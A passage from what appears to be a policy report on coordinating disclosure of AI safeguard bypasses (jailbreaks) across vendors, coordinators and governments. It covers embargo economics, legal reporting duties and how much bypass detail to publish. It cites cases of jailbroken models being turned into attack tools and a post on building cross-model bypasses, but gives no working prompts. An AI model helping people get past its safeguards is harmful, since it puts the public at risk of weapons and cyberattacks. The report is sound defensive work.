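Answering "yes" to the last question stops the normal submission and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing such material as evidence may be illegal. The other answers determine which questions follow. Someone reporting a bypass found in testing would normally answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, then get questions about malicious use. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can have up to 30.

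FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the report. The options include dozens of vendors, government agencies, coordinators and databases. The tool sends the same machine-readable report to each recipient the finder selects, through an automated connection or an official email address. Finders can also download the report and send it themselves. By default, the tool stores no copy on its server.

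This saves work, but a vendor can still reject the report. Google and Meta exclude bypasses from their bounties, and even a well-structured report may be rejected if it goes to the wrong programme. FLARE-AI also relies on the finder to say which models are affected and does not test any others. Its suggested recipients can include incident databases, some of which publish what they receive. Publishing is reasonable for a harm that has already occurred, but a finder with an unfixed bypass should remove those databases from the list before sending the report.

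There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In some sessions, security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They pointed out unclear terms and the lack of an "unknown" option, and its developers made changes. But nobody has yet compared FLARE-AI with existing systems to see whether it produces more reports, faster assessment or better coordination, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future work.

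A better form also won't help people who don't know where to find it. Many of the AI researchers consulted were unaware of the existing reporting options, even those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Fewer still had heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. FLARE-AI's website therefore lists 15 reporting systems and explains when to use each, which may be as useful as the form.

### Sharing between vendors

A vendor that receives a report could warn the others itself. It has staff who understand the technique, and it probably knows whom to call at rival companies. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement of March 2025 gives six companies a channel for such warnings.

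The agreement would not have covered every vendor in the CERT/CC case. Five of the eight vendors in that note (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Meta) are among the six companies, but DeepSeek, Mistral and X are not. If the members had fixed the bypass quietly among themselves, attackers could still have used it on the other three services, whose users would have stayed exposed.

It is hard to tell how much the members use the channel. The Forum credits it with improvements but gives no figures. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Both could be right, either because outsiders would not see a confidential exchange or because the members might share general lessons and their own test results but pass on few reports from outside finders.

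Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to use the channel heavily and to publish how much they use it. The Forum could safely report how many bypasses members had shared, how long they typically took to share them, and how often a recipient found that its own model was affected. If recipients often found that their models were affected, that would be strong evidence for widening the group.

Vendors have mixed incentives to share. A company that warns its rivals admits that someone defeated its safeguards, and helps the rivals avoid an embarrassing incident. In return it can expect warnings from them, as long as everyone contributes. A company that receives many outside reports might feel that it gives more than it gets. The agreement also doesn't determine whom a company tells first. Amazon took its Fable 5 bypass to US officials, although both it and Anthropic had signed the agreement. Amazon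 may have used the Forum's channel too.

Competition law also complicates coordination, because the vendors are direct competitors. Sharing technical details of an attack is fairly safe, though. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, because such information is usually technical and very different from prices or business plans. The agencies were considering conventional cyberattacks, but their reasoning applies equally well to a description of a bypass.

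Agreements about how to respond are riskier, because extra refusals make a model less useful to some customers. If competitors agreed on how much their models should refuse, or delayed releases together, a regulator might ask whether they were protecting the public or avoiding competition. Vendors can largely avoid this by sharing the attack and the test results but deciding separately what to do about them. Excluding rivals could also cause trouble, particularly if large companies received warnings that smaller ones needed but could not get. Admitting any vendor that runs an affected model, on published terms, would be easier to defend.

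### An independent coordinator

A coordinator can reach vendors outside any industry group. In the 2025 case, CERT/CC notified Mistral, a French company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one. DeepSeek replied even though CERT/CC is American and a US government agency sponsored the note, and its statement was the only one CERT/CC published. This is a reason not to assume that Chinese vendors won't cooperate on a more dangerous bypass, though one reply doesn't prove that they would.

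Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a dedicated clearing house for bypasses, which would do more than CERT/CC does now. Besides grading reports, as described earlier, it would:

- take reports all year from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are
- notify all affected vendors and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo
- help vendors share fixes, for example by hosting data for training classifiers
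- help finders publish with credit after the embargo, and pay them from a bounty that the vendors fund
- publish statistics on how common and severe bypasses are, and how long each model's vendor takes to fix them

Notifying all affected vendors at once would avoid a gap like the 33 days between the first and last notices in the CERT/CC case, but the clearing house must know from the start who is affected. It could find out by testing the bypass on each vendor's model before telling anyone. CERT/CC did this on a small scale when it reproduced the earlier ChatGPT bypass.

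Testing first would also reduce the risk of a leak, because unaffected vendors would never see the details. Suppose the clearing house covers 14 vendors, the number in Mozilla's 0DIN bounty, and a bypass works on five of them. If each vendor that receives the report has a 2% chance of leaking it, as in the earlier example, the chance of at least one leak is about 25% if all 14 are told and about 10% if only the five are. The clearing house would need standing permission from the vendors to run these tests. Otherwise it would break their usage policies, as any other finder would.

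A clearing house would also need strong security. A collection of unfixed bypasses and dangerous answers would attract criminals and intelligence agencies, and one break-in could expose every vendor at once. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that centralising information about flaws creates a target, which is one reason their tool does not store reports. A clearing house that grades reports, retests fixes and hosts training data can't avoid storage so easily, but it could keep harmful answers separate from the techniques and delete whatever it no longer needed for testing.

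Checking finders' identities would help keep out people who were trying to learn about other bypasses, but someone who had broken a vendor's rules to find a flaw might not want to give a name. CERT/CC and Anthropic's security programme already accept anonymous reports. A clearing house could do the same and require identification only from people who wanted payment or access to its discussions.

Reports about open-weight models need to go to more recipients. The developer can use a report to improve its next release, but the companies that host copies of the model are often better able to protect current users, because they can add a classifier without changing the model. A finder is unlikely to know all of these hosts, and the original developer may not either. A coordinator could notify the largest ones, along with download platforms such as Hugging Face. If the bypass also threatens hosted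 closed models, it would be sensible to tell these companies later, or to give them only the classifier data.

Nobody has yet set up the full clearing house. Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider FLARE-AI an early step, because it sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process and two of its designers work at CERT. They note that it depends on vendors choosing to engage. CERT/CC can publish a report if a vendor doesn't reply, which puts some pressure on vendors. That threat is weaker when the report could help people build weapons, because CERT/CC would hesitate to publish it.

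### Reporting to a government

The fourth route is to tell a government, which can contact every vendor and, if necessary, compel some of them to act. In the Fable 5 dispute this took about a day, but officials acted before anyone had agreed on how serious the bypass was.

CNAS's proposed standing process is meant to make such decisions more predictable. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the NSA would take in new reports, reproduce each bypass and its variants, and test it on models "across the ecosystem". They would then grade the risk, share information within the US government and authorise publication. They would also meet model providers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

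Testing across many models is the most valuable part of the proposal for a transferable bypass, because it would identify the affected vendors early. CAISI is well placed to do this, having already worked with vendors on testing before release. But the proposal, which responds to a bypass of one company's model, provides for sharing within the government and does not say when the other vendors would be told. The process would need a rule for telling them, because otherwise officials could spend weeks assessing a bypass while six companies that could fix it did not know about it.

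CNAS would also have to define "authorise". A government can control what its own staff publish, but a finder who has signed nothing might publish anyway, and a foreign finder would have even less reason to wait. If the government tried to stop them, finders might stop reporting to it. An advisory role, in which officials could ask for more time and explain why, would probably keep more finders involved.

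The NSA's involvement raises the worry, familiar from software vulnerabilities, that an intelligence agency would exploit a flaw before the vendor could fix it. Finders and foreign vendors would want a public commitment to pass every confirmed bypass to the affected vendor. That commitment would be more believable if CAISI ran intake and the NSA were consulted only about severity.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 also provides for a clearing house, but it may not take bypasses, since a body meant for software flaws may have no procedure for them. Just over three weeks after the order, CNAS still saw a need for a new process and did not mention the clearing house. CERT/CC is the safer choice until the government says plainly that the clearing house covers bypasses, because CERT/CC has already accepted them.

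### How the routes compare

| | Finder to each vendor | Vendor to vendor | Independent coordinator | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast for the first vendor, slower for the rest | Potentially very fast among members | 33 days between first and last notices in 2025; faster with prior testing | One day in the Fable 5 dispute, for one vendor |
| Leak risk | Rises with each vendor told | Confined to members | Lower if only affected vendors get details, but stored reports are a target | Depends on how many agencies see the report |
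| Competition law | Little concern | Most concern, especially over joint responses | Little, if vendors decide separately how to respond | Little, if vendors decide separately how to respond |
| Smaller and foreign vendors | Depends on the finder's knowledge | Left out unless they join | Reached Mistral and DeepSeek in 2025 | Foreign vendors may stay away |
| Open-weight developers | Finder may miss companies hosting copies | Only members hear | Can notify developers and large hosts | Can notify domestic hosts most easily |
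| Finders' trust | Weak where vendors demand NDAs or don't reply | Finder has no say in who hears | Probably strongest, but few AI researchers know of it | Divided, especially if the NSA takes part |

An independent coordinator does best on most of these tests, mainly because it can reach vendors that don't belong to the same group or answer to the same government. It is not the fastest, so a finder has no reason to wait for it before warning a vendor whose model is clearly vulnerable. The finder could report to that vendor and the coordinator on the same day and mention each report in the other, so that the vendor doesn't mistake a shared flaw for one that affects only its own model. The finder should send both reports before signing any NDA.

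The other two routes are more useful once vendors have the report. Forum members can then share classifier data and test results faster than a coordinator could arrange the exchange. A government can judge whether a bypass gives real help with weapons, and can warn likely targets. Neither the Forum nor the government needs to control who hears about the bypass to do this.

### Legal duties to notify

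Most of this coordination depends on goodwill, because the main AI laws require reports of incidents, and a bypass is usually not one. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a safety or security policy, and an incident as an event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards in a test has found a flaw, which leads to an incident if a criminal later uses the same bypass to injure people.

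The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, follows a similar division. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, and Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A bypass that has led to none of these doesn't qualify, however dangerous it might become. Article 55 also requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a serious bypass might oblige a vendor to revise its safeguards, but the vendor would not have to tell other vendors about it.

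California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and certain cases of stolen model parameters, loss of control and deception by a model. A bypass that a researcher demonstrates in a test would not normally qualify.

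The EU's Cyber Resilience Act comes closer to covering flaws, because it requires a warning within 24 hours about those that attackers are actively exploiting. But it applies to products with digital elements, so it would more readily cover a device or app with a built-in model than a model available only as an online service. It is also uncertain whether a bypass would count as a vulnerability under the Act.

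A legislature could close part of this gap by requiring a vendor to tell a coordinator when it confirms that a serious bypass also works on another company's model. The duty would be narrow and would override any conflicting NDA, but a vendor could avoid it by never testing other companies' models. It would be harder to avoid if it applied to every serious bypass that a vendor confirmed on its own model, leaving the coordinator to find out who else was affected. The coordinator would then receive many reports that concerned only one vendor, and would need staff and model access to sort through them.

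## How long a shared flaw should stay secret

Whoever coordinates a report has to decide when to make the flaw public. Publishing early exposes the users of vendors that are still working on a fix, but waiting allows more time for leaks and rediscovery. Economists have modelled this choice for software, and some data exist on how vendors respond to publication and how often people rediscover flaws. Almost no such data exist for bypasses, so the software figures have to serve as a starting point.

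### Why a deadline speeds up fixes

In 2008 Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu published an influential model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In it, a social planner like CERT/CC gives the vendor a protected period and then publishes the flaw. The vendor decides when to release a patch, and a faster patch costs it more. A few attackers may find the flaw and use it to harm users while it is secret, and many more will do so once it is public.

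The vendor bears only part of its users' losses, for example through lost sales, so without outside pressure it usually patches later than would be best for everyone. The threat of publication makes delay more expensive for the vendor. A planner seeking the best overall outcome therefore sets a shorter secrecy period than the vendor would like, and the vendor sometimes releases its patch exactly on the deadline.

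In a simplified version with invented numbers, fixing a flaw in *t* weeks costs the vendor 100/*t* million dollars, so a 10-week fix costs $10 million and a 20-week fix costs $5 million. Until the fix arrives, attackers cause $1 million of harm a week if the flaw is secret and $4 million if it is public. The vendor bears a quarter of that harm and picks the fix date that minimises its own costs.

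| Deadline | Fix arrives | Cost of the fix | Harm to users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Week 20 | $5m | $20m | $25m |
| 15 weeks | Week 15 | $6.7m | $15m | $21.7m |
| 10 weeks | Week 10 | $10m | $10m | $20m |
| 5 weeks | Week 10 | $10m | $25m | $35m |
| Immediate publication | Week 10 | $10m | $40m | $50m |

With no deadline, the vendor finishes the fix at week 20, when another week's delay would save it no more than its quarter of the extra harm. A 10-week deadline brings the fix forward to week 10. A five-week deadline brings it no sooner, because even with the flaw public, the vendor does not find it worthwhile to finish before week 10, and users are exposed from week 5 until then.

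How long a vendor takes to fix a flaw depends heavily on its share of the harm. If it bore a sixteenth of the harm instead of a quarter, it would take 40 weeks without a deadline. This is a reason to expect deadlines to matter more for bypasses than for ordinary bugs, since the victims of an attack planned with a model's help are often not the vendor's customers.

Arora, Telang and Xu also found that a longer protected period does not always produce a better patch. If some users can protect themselves with a workaround, the planner can shorten the period further, though this may hurt the users who can't. A business that builds on a hosted model might similarly add its own filter, but only if someone tells it about the problem.

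Another model, in *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, includes vendors whose updates reveal flaws, users who decide whether installing an update is worth the trouble, and a hacker who looks for ways in. Disclosure can be the best policy only when searching for unknown flaws takes the hacker little effort. The hacker would then probably have found the flaw anyway, so publishing it helps the hacker less. If AI tools make searching easy, they strengthen the case for short embargoes.

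### One deadline for several vendors

Hasan Cavusoglu, Huseyin Cavusoglu and Srinivasan Raghunathan extended this kind of analysis to shared flaws in 2007, in *Efficiency of Vulnerability Disclosure Mechanisms to Disseminate Vulnerability Knowledge*, and were more sceptical about deadlines. In their model, the best policy for a single vendor always produces a patch, but not always because of the threat of publication, since sometimes the vendor will release one without a time limit.

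They found that when several vendors share a flaw, even the best policy cannot guarantee that every vendor will patch. When that policy does get every vendor to patch, the best protected period falls between the periods that would suit each vendor separately. A coordinator therefore need not always lengthen the embargo when it adds a vendor.

Extending the earlier example shows why. Suppose a large vendor has five times the repair costs and five times the harm shown in the table, so its best deadline is still 10 weeks. A small vendor has the same harm as in the table, but the flaw is four times as expensive for it to fix, so its best deadline is 20 weeks. The best single deadline for the two is about 16 weeks, with a total cost of about $163 million. A 10-week deadline would cost $170 million because the small vendor would still be exposed when the flaw became public, and a 20-week deadline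 would cost $165 million because the large vendor would take longer than it needed to fix the flaw.

Separate dates would do better than any of these. If the large vendor fixed its product by week 10 and the small one by week 20, and the flaw stayed secret until week 20, the total would be $140 million. But the week 10 date would be hard to enforce. Publishing the flaw if the large vendor missed that date would mostly hurt the small vendor's users, so the coordinator would need some other sanction, such as announcing which vendor was late.

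### What the patch records show

The main evidence that publication speeds up fixes comes from a 2010 study by Arora, Telang, Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*. Using records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus, they estimated the chance at any given moment that a vendor without a patch would release one. Disclosure multiplied that chance by nearly two and a half. If the chance were otherwise constant, disclosure would cut an average wait of ten weeks to about four. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors responded faster than closed-source ones.

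This supports the theory, but the flaws published early weren't a random sample, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws that became public. The study is also better evidence about the effect of publishing a flaw than of threatening to, and a coordinator hopes the threat will be enough.

Sharing a flaw seems to make vendors faster too. In *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005) separated two pressures on vendors. The risk that another affected vendor may patch first, and so reveal the flaw, brought patches forward by about 24 days. The risk that customers may compare a slow vendor with its rivals brought them forward by 52 days on average. Larger vendors also patched sooner, by about two and a half days for every 10% of extra sales.

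Those figures come from an early workshop paper. In the later journal article, *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) still found that vendors respond to other companies with the same flaw, both direct rivals and companies in other markets. But competition may not help everywhere. In *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, Jo (2024) studied web browsers, which are free, and found that vendors can patch faster in a more concentrated market.

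A joint embargo weakens both pressures that Arora and Forman's group measured. Vendors that have promised to stay quiet until the same day have less to fear from a rival's early patch, and customers who don't know about the flaw can't compare how vendors handle it. The pressures are even weaker for hosted models, because outsiders are less likely to notice when those are fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearing house to publish statistics on repair times. This could restore some of the competitive pressure, because vendors that expected to be compared would have a reason to hurry even while the bypass was secret.

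### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The case for a long embargo depends on nobody else finding the flaw in the meantime. The best-documented estimates date from 2017 and differ widely.

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris looked for duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL. They counted a flaw as rediscovered only if two different parties had reported it, which was true of 12.7% of the flaws overall. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Earlier studies had put the rediscovery rate between 1% and 9%, including one by Andy Ozment that found just under 8% in Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004.

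Herr and his co-authors' original figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* gave as 15% to 20%, were too high because they relied on labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of the "duplicates" there were repeat reports from one person or came from Google's automated testing system. When the researchers checked the records by hand, the rates for Chrome and Firefox fell by about three percentage points. They still counted Google's testing system as a discoverer when the other report came from someone else, which is reasonable because an attacker could run a similar system.

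Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, reached a much lower figure. They had access to more than 200 flaws unknown to the vendors, and the chance that someone else would find one within a year was only about 6%, The Hill reported. An average of 6.9 years passed between the flaws' private discovery and public disclosure, according to Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years*.

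Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws each team could see. RAND studied a private stock of flaws with working exploits, and people who keep such stocks have good reason to favour flaws that others will miss. RAND could also detect a rediscovery only if it became public. The Harvard team studied flaws that people had reported to vendors, in products that many researchers test. As Herr and colleagues point out, different groups look for different flaws, and an intelligence agency may be able to use some that a less capable group would pass over.

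More than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. In that month, someone else found at least 6.5% of the Chrome flaws and 13% of the Android flaws, or roughly 1.5% and 3% a week, compared with about 0.1% a week at RAND's rate. The early peak is partly due to the method, because once a vendor fixes a flaw, nobody else can report it. But it also suggests that when many researchers are able to find a flaw, several may find it at about the same time.

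Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for bypasses. It could be higher than for software, because any chatbot user can look for one and chatbot users far outnumber security researchers. But a bypass that took an expert team weeks to develop may be much harder to find by chance. Organisations that run bounties could estimate the rate by counting duplicate submissions, as the Harvard team did, though they would first have to agree on when two differently worded prompts use the same technique.

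### Shorter deadlines for software in 2026

For years, the usual deadline for disclosing a software flaw was 90 days. *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls this the baseline on which the industry has converged, but that consensus is now weakening.

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the company's 90-day deadline to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for all others. The change applies to flaws that Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. The company will also turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without a reply, instead of 30. It says, without giving figures, that it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, and that when one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

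This policy covers flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software. It does not cover bypasses of Anthropic's own models or set a deadline for Anthropic to fix them.

Other evidence for the change is mostly anecdotal. A researcher named Anand reported a flaw in April that let shoppers get items without paying, and learned that ten other people had reported it in the previous six weeks, according to Tokenfeed's *AI reverse engineers security patches into exploits in 30 minutes*. Anand also used a language model to turn a published patch into a working exploit in half an hour. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports Anand's advice that vendors should start fixing critical flaws as soon as a report arrives and researchers should stop waiting 90 days. One flaw cannot establish a general rate, but eleven reports in six weeks would have been hard to reconcile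 with the 2017 estimates.

The table compares Anthropic's deadlines with those of CERT/CC and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The Project Zero entry follows the team's 2025 policy.

| | Usual deadline | If attackers are using the flaw | Can the deadline move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero | 90 days | 7 days | Up to 14 extra days if a fix is imminent |
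| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner | Yes, in exceptional cases |
| Anthropic, reports made before 2027 | 90 days | 7 days | Yes, by arrangement |
| Anthropic, reports made from 2027 | 30 days for severe flaws, 45 for others | 7 days | Yes, for flaws that are slow to fix |

Anthropic's exceptions include critical infrastructure and flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Its new deadline for less serious flaws matches the one CERT/CC has used for years, so the change is less radical than a comparison with Project Zero's deadline suggests.

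Announcing the secrecy period in advance helps, however long it is. CERT/CC advises finders and vendors to declare their policies so that nobody is surprised, and notes that some finders allow no exceptions. It also describes disclosure as a repeated game whose players share what they have learned. If a vendor has a reputation for ignoring reports, people may stop sending them, and the vendor may then learn of its next flaw when the public does.

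### A worked example with six vendors

The figures in this example are invented, but they show how the number of vendors changes the problem. Suppose that each week there is a 2% chance that an outsider rediscovers a bypass and a 0.5% chance that any given vendor leaks it, all independently. With *n* vendors, the chance that the secret survives *w* weeks is

(0.98 × 0.995ⁿ)ʷ

A rediscovery rate of 2% a week is within the range that the Chrome and Android data imply for the first month. The example assumes that this early rate continues, which would add up to about 65% over a year, far above either of the 2017 estimates.

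Suppose also that each vendor's time to fix the bypass follows an exponential distribution with an average of three weeks. A vendor that has not finished then has the same chance of finishing in the next week, however long it has already taken. Three weeks is plausible for a vendor under pressure. Anthropic trained its new Fable 5 classifier in less time than that in June, while the model was offline.

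| Weeks | Still secret, one vendor told | Still secret, six vendors told | All six vendors have a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 82% | 16% |
| 8 | 82% | 67% | 65% |
| 13 | 72% | 52% | 92% |

A 13-week embargo, about the traditional 90 days, gives nearly every vendor time to finish its fix, but with six vendors the chance that the flaw stays secret that long is little better than even. The flaw is much more likely to stay secret for four weeks, but that is too short for the whole group to finish, even though an average vendor needs only three weeks.

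The slowest vendor causes the difficulty. With six vendors at work, the first finishes after half a week on average (3 ÷ 6). Five are then left, and the next takes another 0.6 weeks (3 ÷ 5), and so on until the last vendor, which takes three more weeks by itself. The total is

3 × (1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3 + 1/2 + 1) = 7.35 weeks

If everyone keeps the bypass secret until the last vendor has fixed it, the chance that someone else rediscovers it first is about 30%, compared with about 7% for a single vendor. Rediscovery may not lead to an attack, since the second finder may be as well-meaning as the first.

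The coordinator can shorten the wait by getting vendors to help each other. If shared classifier data cut the average fix time from three weeks to one, the slowest of six vendors would take about two and a half weeks. That would help more than moving the deadline. The example assumes that vendors' fix times are independent, which they won't be in practice. Vendors may all struggle with the same difficult bypass, or all benefit when one works out a fix.

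If the chance of rediscovery rose to 10% a week, the secret would survive 13 weeks only 24% of the time with one vendor and 17% with six. Both figures are low, and they are close together because outsiders have become a bigger threat to the secret than the vendors are. Keeping the list of vendors short would therefore protect very little, and the right response to rapid rediscovery is to tell every affected vendor quickly and end the embargo sooner.

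### What counts as a fix

These calculations all assume that a vendor either has a fix or doesn't. So before setting a deadline, the coordinator has to agree with the vendors on how rarely the bypass must succeed, in repeated tests of the reported prompts and some variants, for it to count as fixed.

That level needs to account for repeated attempts. If a fix blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the vendor also detects the attempts and closes the account after five, the chance falls to about 5%. So a coordinator that tests only the classifier could underrate a vendor with good account controls, or pass one that lets attackers keep trying.

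Part of the delay before publishing the details of a software flaw gives users time to install the patch. This is why Anthropic will withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch is available. A bypass of a hosted model doesn't need this period, as long as the fix also covers any older versions that business customers still use.

### Staggered dates

In the CERT/CC case of 2025, the single publication date gave OpenAI 50 days and X only 17, apparently by accident.

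It would be fairer to count each vendor's time to fix the bypass from the day it received a usable report, and to set a separate date for publication. Suppose the coordinator gives each vendor 30 days and caps the embargo at 60. A vendor identified two weeks after the embargo begins still gets its 30 days. One identified on day 50 would have only ten before publication, so the coordinator might extend the cap once, for a stated number of days. Without a cap, each newly identified vendor could prolong the secrecy for the rest.

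Serious bypasses are another reason to set separate dates for the fix and for publication. Anthropic's new software policy gives the most serious flaws the shortest deadlines, because those flaws put users in the most danger until they are fixed. The same reasoning supports a short deadline for fixing a serious bypass, but publishing the technique on that date could be very harmful if any vendor was late. With separate dates, the coordinator can hold vendors to 30 days and keep the technique secret for longer.

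The vendors then need a reason to meet the earlier date. Project Zero offers a precedent. Since 2025, it has announced the affected vendor and product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details. An AI coordinator could instead wait until the 30 days are over and name only the vendors that had not finished. This might direct attackers to the weakest models, so for the most dangerous bypasses it would be safer to tell governments and the vendors' large customers in confidence.

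### When attackers already have it

Software disclosure policies set a much shorter deadline once attackers are using a flaw. Publication then reveals less to attackers, and it lets users install a patch, switch off a feature or look for signs of a break-in.

Users of a hosted model can do almost none of this. If a few criminals are using a bypass, publishing the technique after seven days would give it to thousands of other people while doing little for the public. Evidence of misuse should instead speed up the private response. The coordinator would tell any affected vendor that didn't yet know, and would alert the authorities if the misuse threatened lives. Vendors would switch on a crude block that they could refine later, even if it refused some harmless requests for a while.

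Usually only the vendor can see what people type into its model, so a coordinator who needs to know whether a bypass is being misused would need each vendor to search its records when a report arrives and promptly say whether it found anything. A vendor might not want to admit that it found misuse, but the others need to know because someone who has used a bypass on one model can easily try it on theirs. Finding no misuse in vendors' records would be weak reassurance if an open-weight model is also affected.

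An independent report from a second finder warrants a milder response. It doesn't show that attackers have the bypass, but it suggests the technique is easier to find than the coordinator assumed. For this reason, the OpenSSL maintainers published Heartbleed two days earlier than planned. A coordinator of a bypass could bring the vendors' deadlines forward and ask the second finder to join the embargo, but keep the publication date unchanged unless more reports arrived.

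If the full technique appears online, the embargo no longer keeps it from attackers, so the vendors should be free to discuss it openly.

### Fixes that are never complete

Some bypasses may exploit something that vendors cannot remove without making the model much less useful. As with open-weight models, an embargo that waited for a complete fix would never end, and a vendor could keep any bypass secret by saying it was still working on a fix. The economic models are little help here, because in them the vendor can always fix the flaw if it spends enough.

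The deadline could instead require each vendor to do what it can by a fixed date and to state what remains unfixed. A vendor might report that the bypass now succeeds in 3% of attempts instead of 90%, that further blocking would affect too many legitimate users, and that it has restricted the most capable version of its model to customers whose identity it has checked. The coordinator would test the 3% figure and then lift the embargo on disclosing that the problem exists. It could still withhold the working prompts.

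Vendors will sometimes have a good case for more time, especially when a proper fix requires retraining the model. A coordinator could grant an extension if the vendor had deployed a temporary block, gave a date for the proper fix and showed in a new test that the block still worked. It should refuse a second request that gives the same reason as the first, because otherwise the slowest vendor would decide when everyone else could discuss the flaw publicly.

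## What to publish, and when

A coordinator can lift an embargo without revealing everything at once. It can announce that a bypass exists but keep the working prompts secret, or explain the method but leave out the dangerous answers. As the details get more specific, they help attackers more and everyone else less.

### Six levels of detail

| Detail | Who gains | What attackers gain | What could justify release |
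|---|---|---|---|
| That a bypass exists | Users and regulators | Very little | Someone other than the finder has reproduced it |
| Which vendors it affects | Business customers, regulators and companies that build on those models | A list of targets | Each named vendor has a fix or has missed its deadline |
| Its general class | Other vendors and researchers, who can look for similar weaknesses | A place to start looking | The hosted models resist the reported prompts and simple variants |
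| The method | Researchers, and vendors outside the embargo | Enough for a skilled person to rebuild the bypass | Experts given the description cannot rebuild it on the fixed models |
| Working prompts | Researchers repeating the tests | A tool that needs no skill | For the public, proof that the prompts no longer work on any model capable of serious harm |
| Harmful outputs | The specialists who grade them | The dangerous information itself | Nothing, for the public |

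Announcing that an AI bypass exists is less risky than announcing that a software flaw exists. News of the 2008 DNS flaw sent people looking for it. With AI models, though, attackers hardly need an announcement to start looking. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports a 100% success rate in finding universal bypasses across frontier models, so attackers can already assume that any given model has one.

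It is hard to describe a bypass's general class without giving away the method. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests how little work may remain for someone with the right starting point. Its author needed two or three hours to get a bypass working reliably on one model, and about three days to confirm that it worked unchanged on three of four frontier models.

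Working prompts save attackers even those few hours. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports that a Russian-speaking hacker called Trim built a commercial attack tool on bypassed Claude models. Buyers of such a tool don't need to know how the bypass works. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to bypass safeguards so they can use AI to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks. A group that has to teach these skills would have an obvious use for prompts it could copy.

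### Attacks after software flaws become public

Three studies measured what attackers did before and after software flaws became public. In the earliest, *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang used 14 honeypots, decoy computers with no legitimate traffic, so almost anything that arrives is an attack. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

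Arora and colleagues compared flaws that became public with flaws that were still secret. Publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. When a flaw and its patch were published together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. They concluded that attackers get useful information from patches.

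These estimates are shaky. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks. Nearly all of the 0.74 comes from the first three of eight comparisons between periods, and in the other five, publication made almost no difference on average. In a separate regression, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 attacks a day, and patching a public flaw increased attacks instead of reducing them. Honeypots also miss attacks aimed at a particular organisation and don't show how much damage an attack would have done.

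Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham's *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) uses far more data. They analysed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms, they write in a summary for LSE Business Review. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's class notes on the paper. The paper compares full disclosure, meaning immediate publication, with limited disclosure, in which the vendor or a security company learns of the vulnerability first.

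After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and a firm not yet attacked was more likely to be attacked on any given day. The effect was stronger in busy periods. But the total number of attacks was about the same under full and limited disclosure, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. Mitra and Ransbotham infer that full disclosure made defenders act faster, and they caution that their results don't prove limited disclosure is better. Finders chose which policy to follow, so the two groups of flaws may have differed in other ways.

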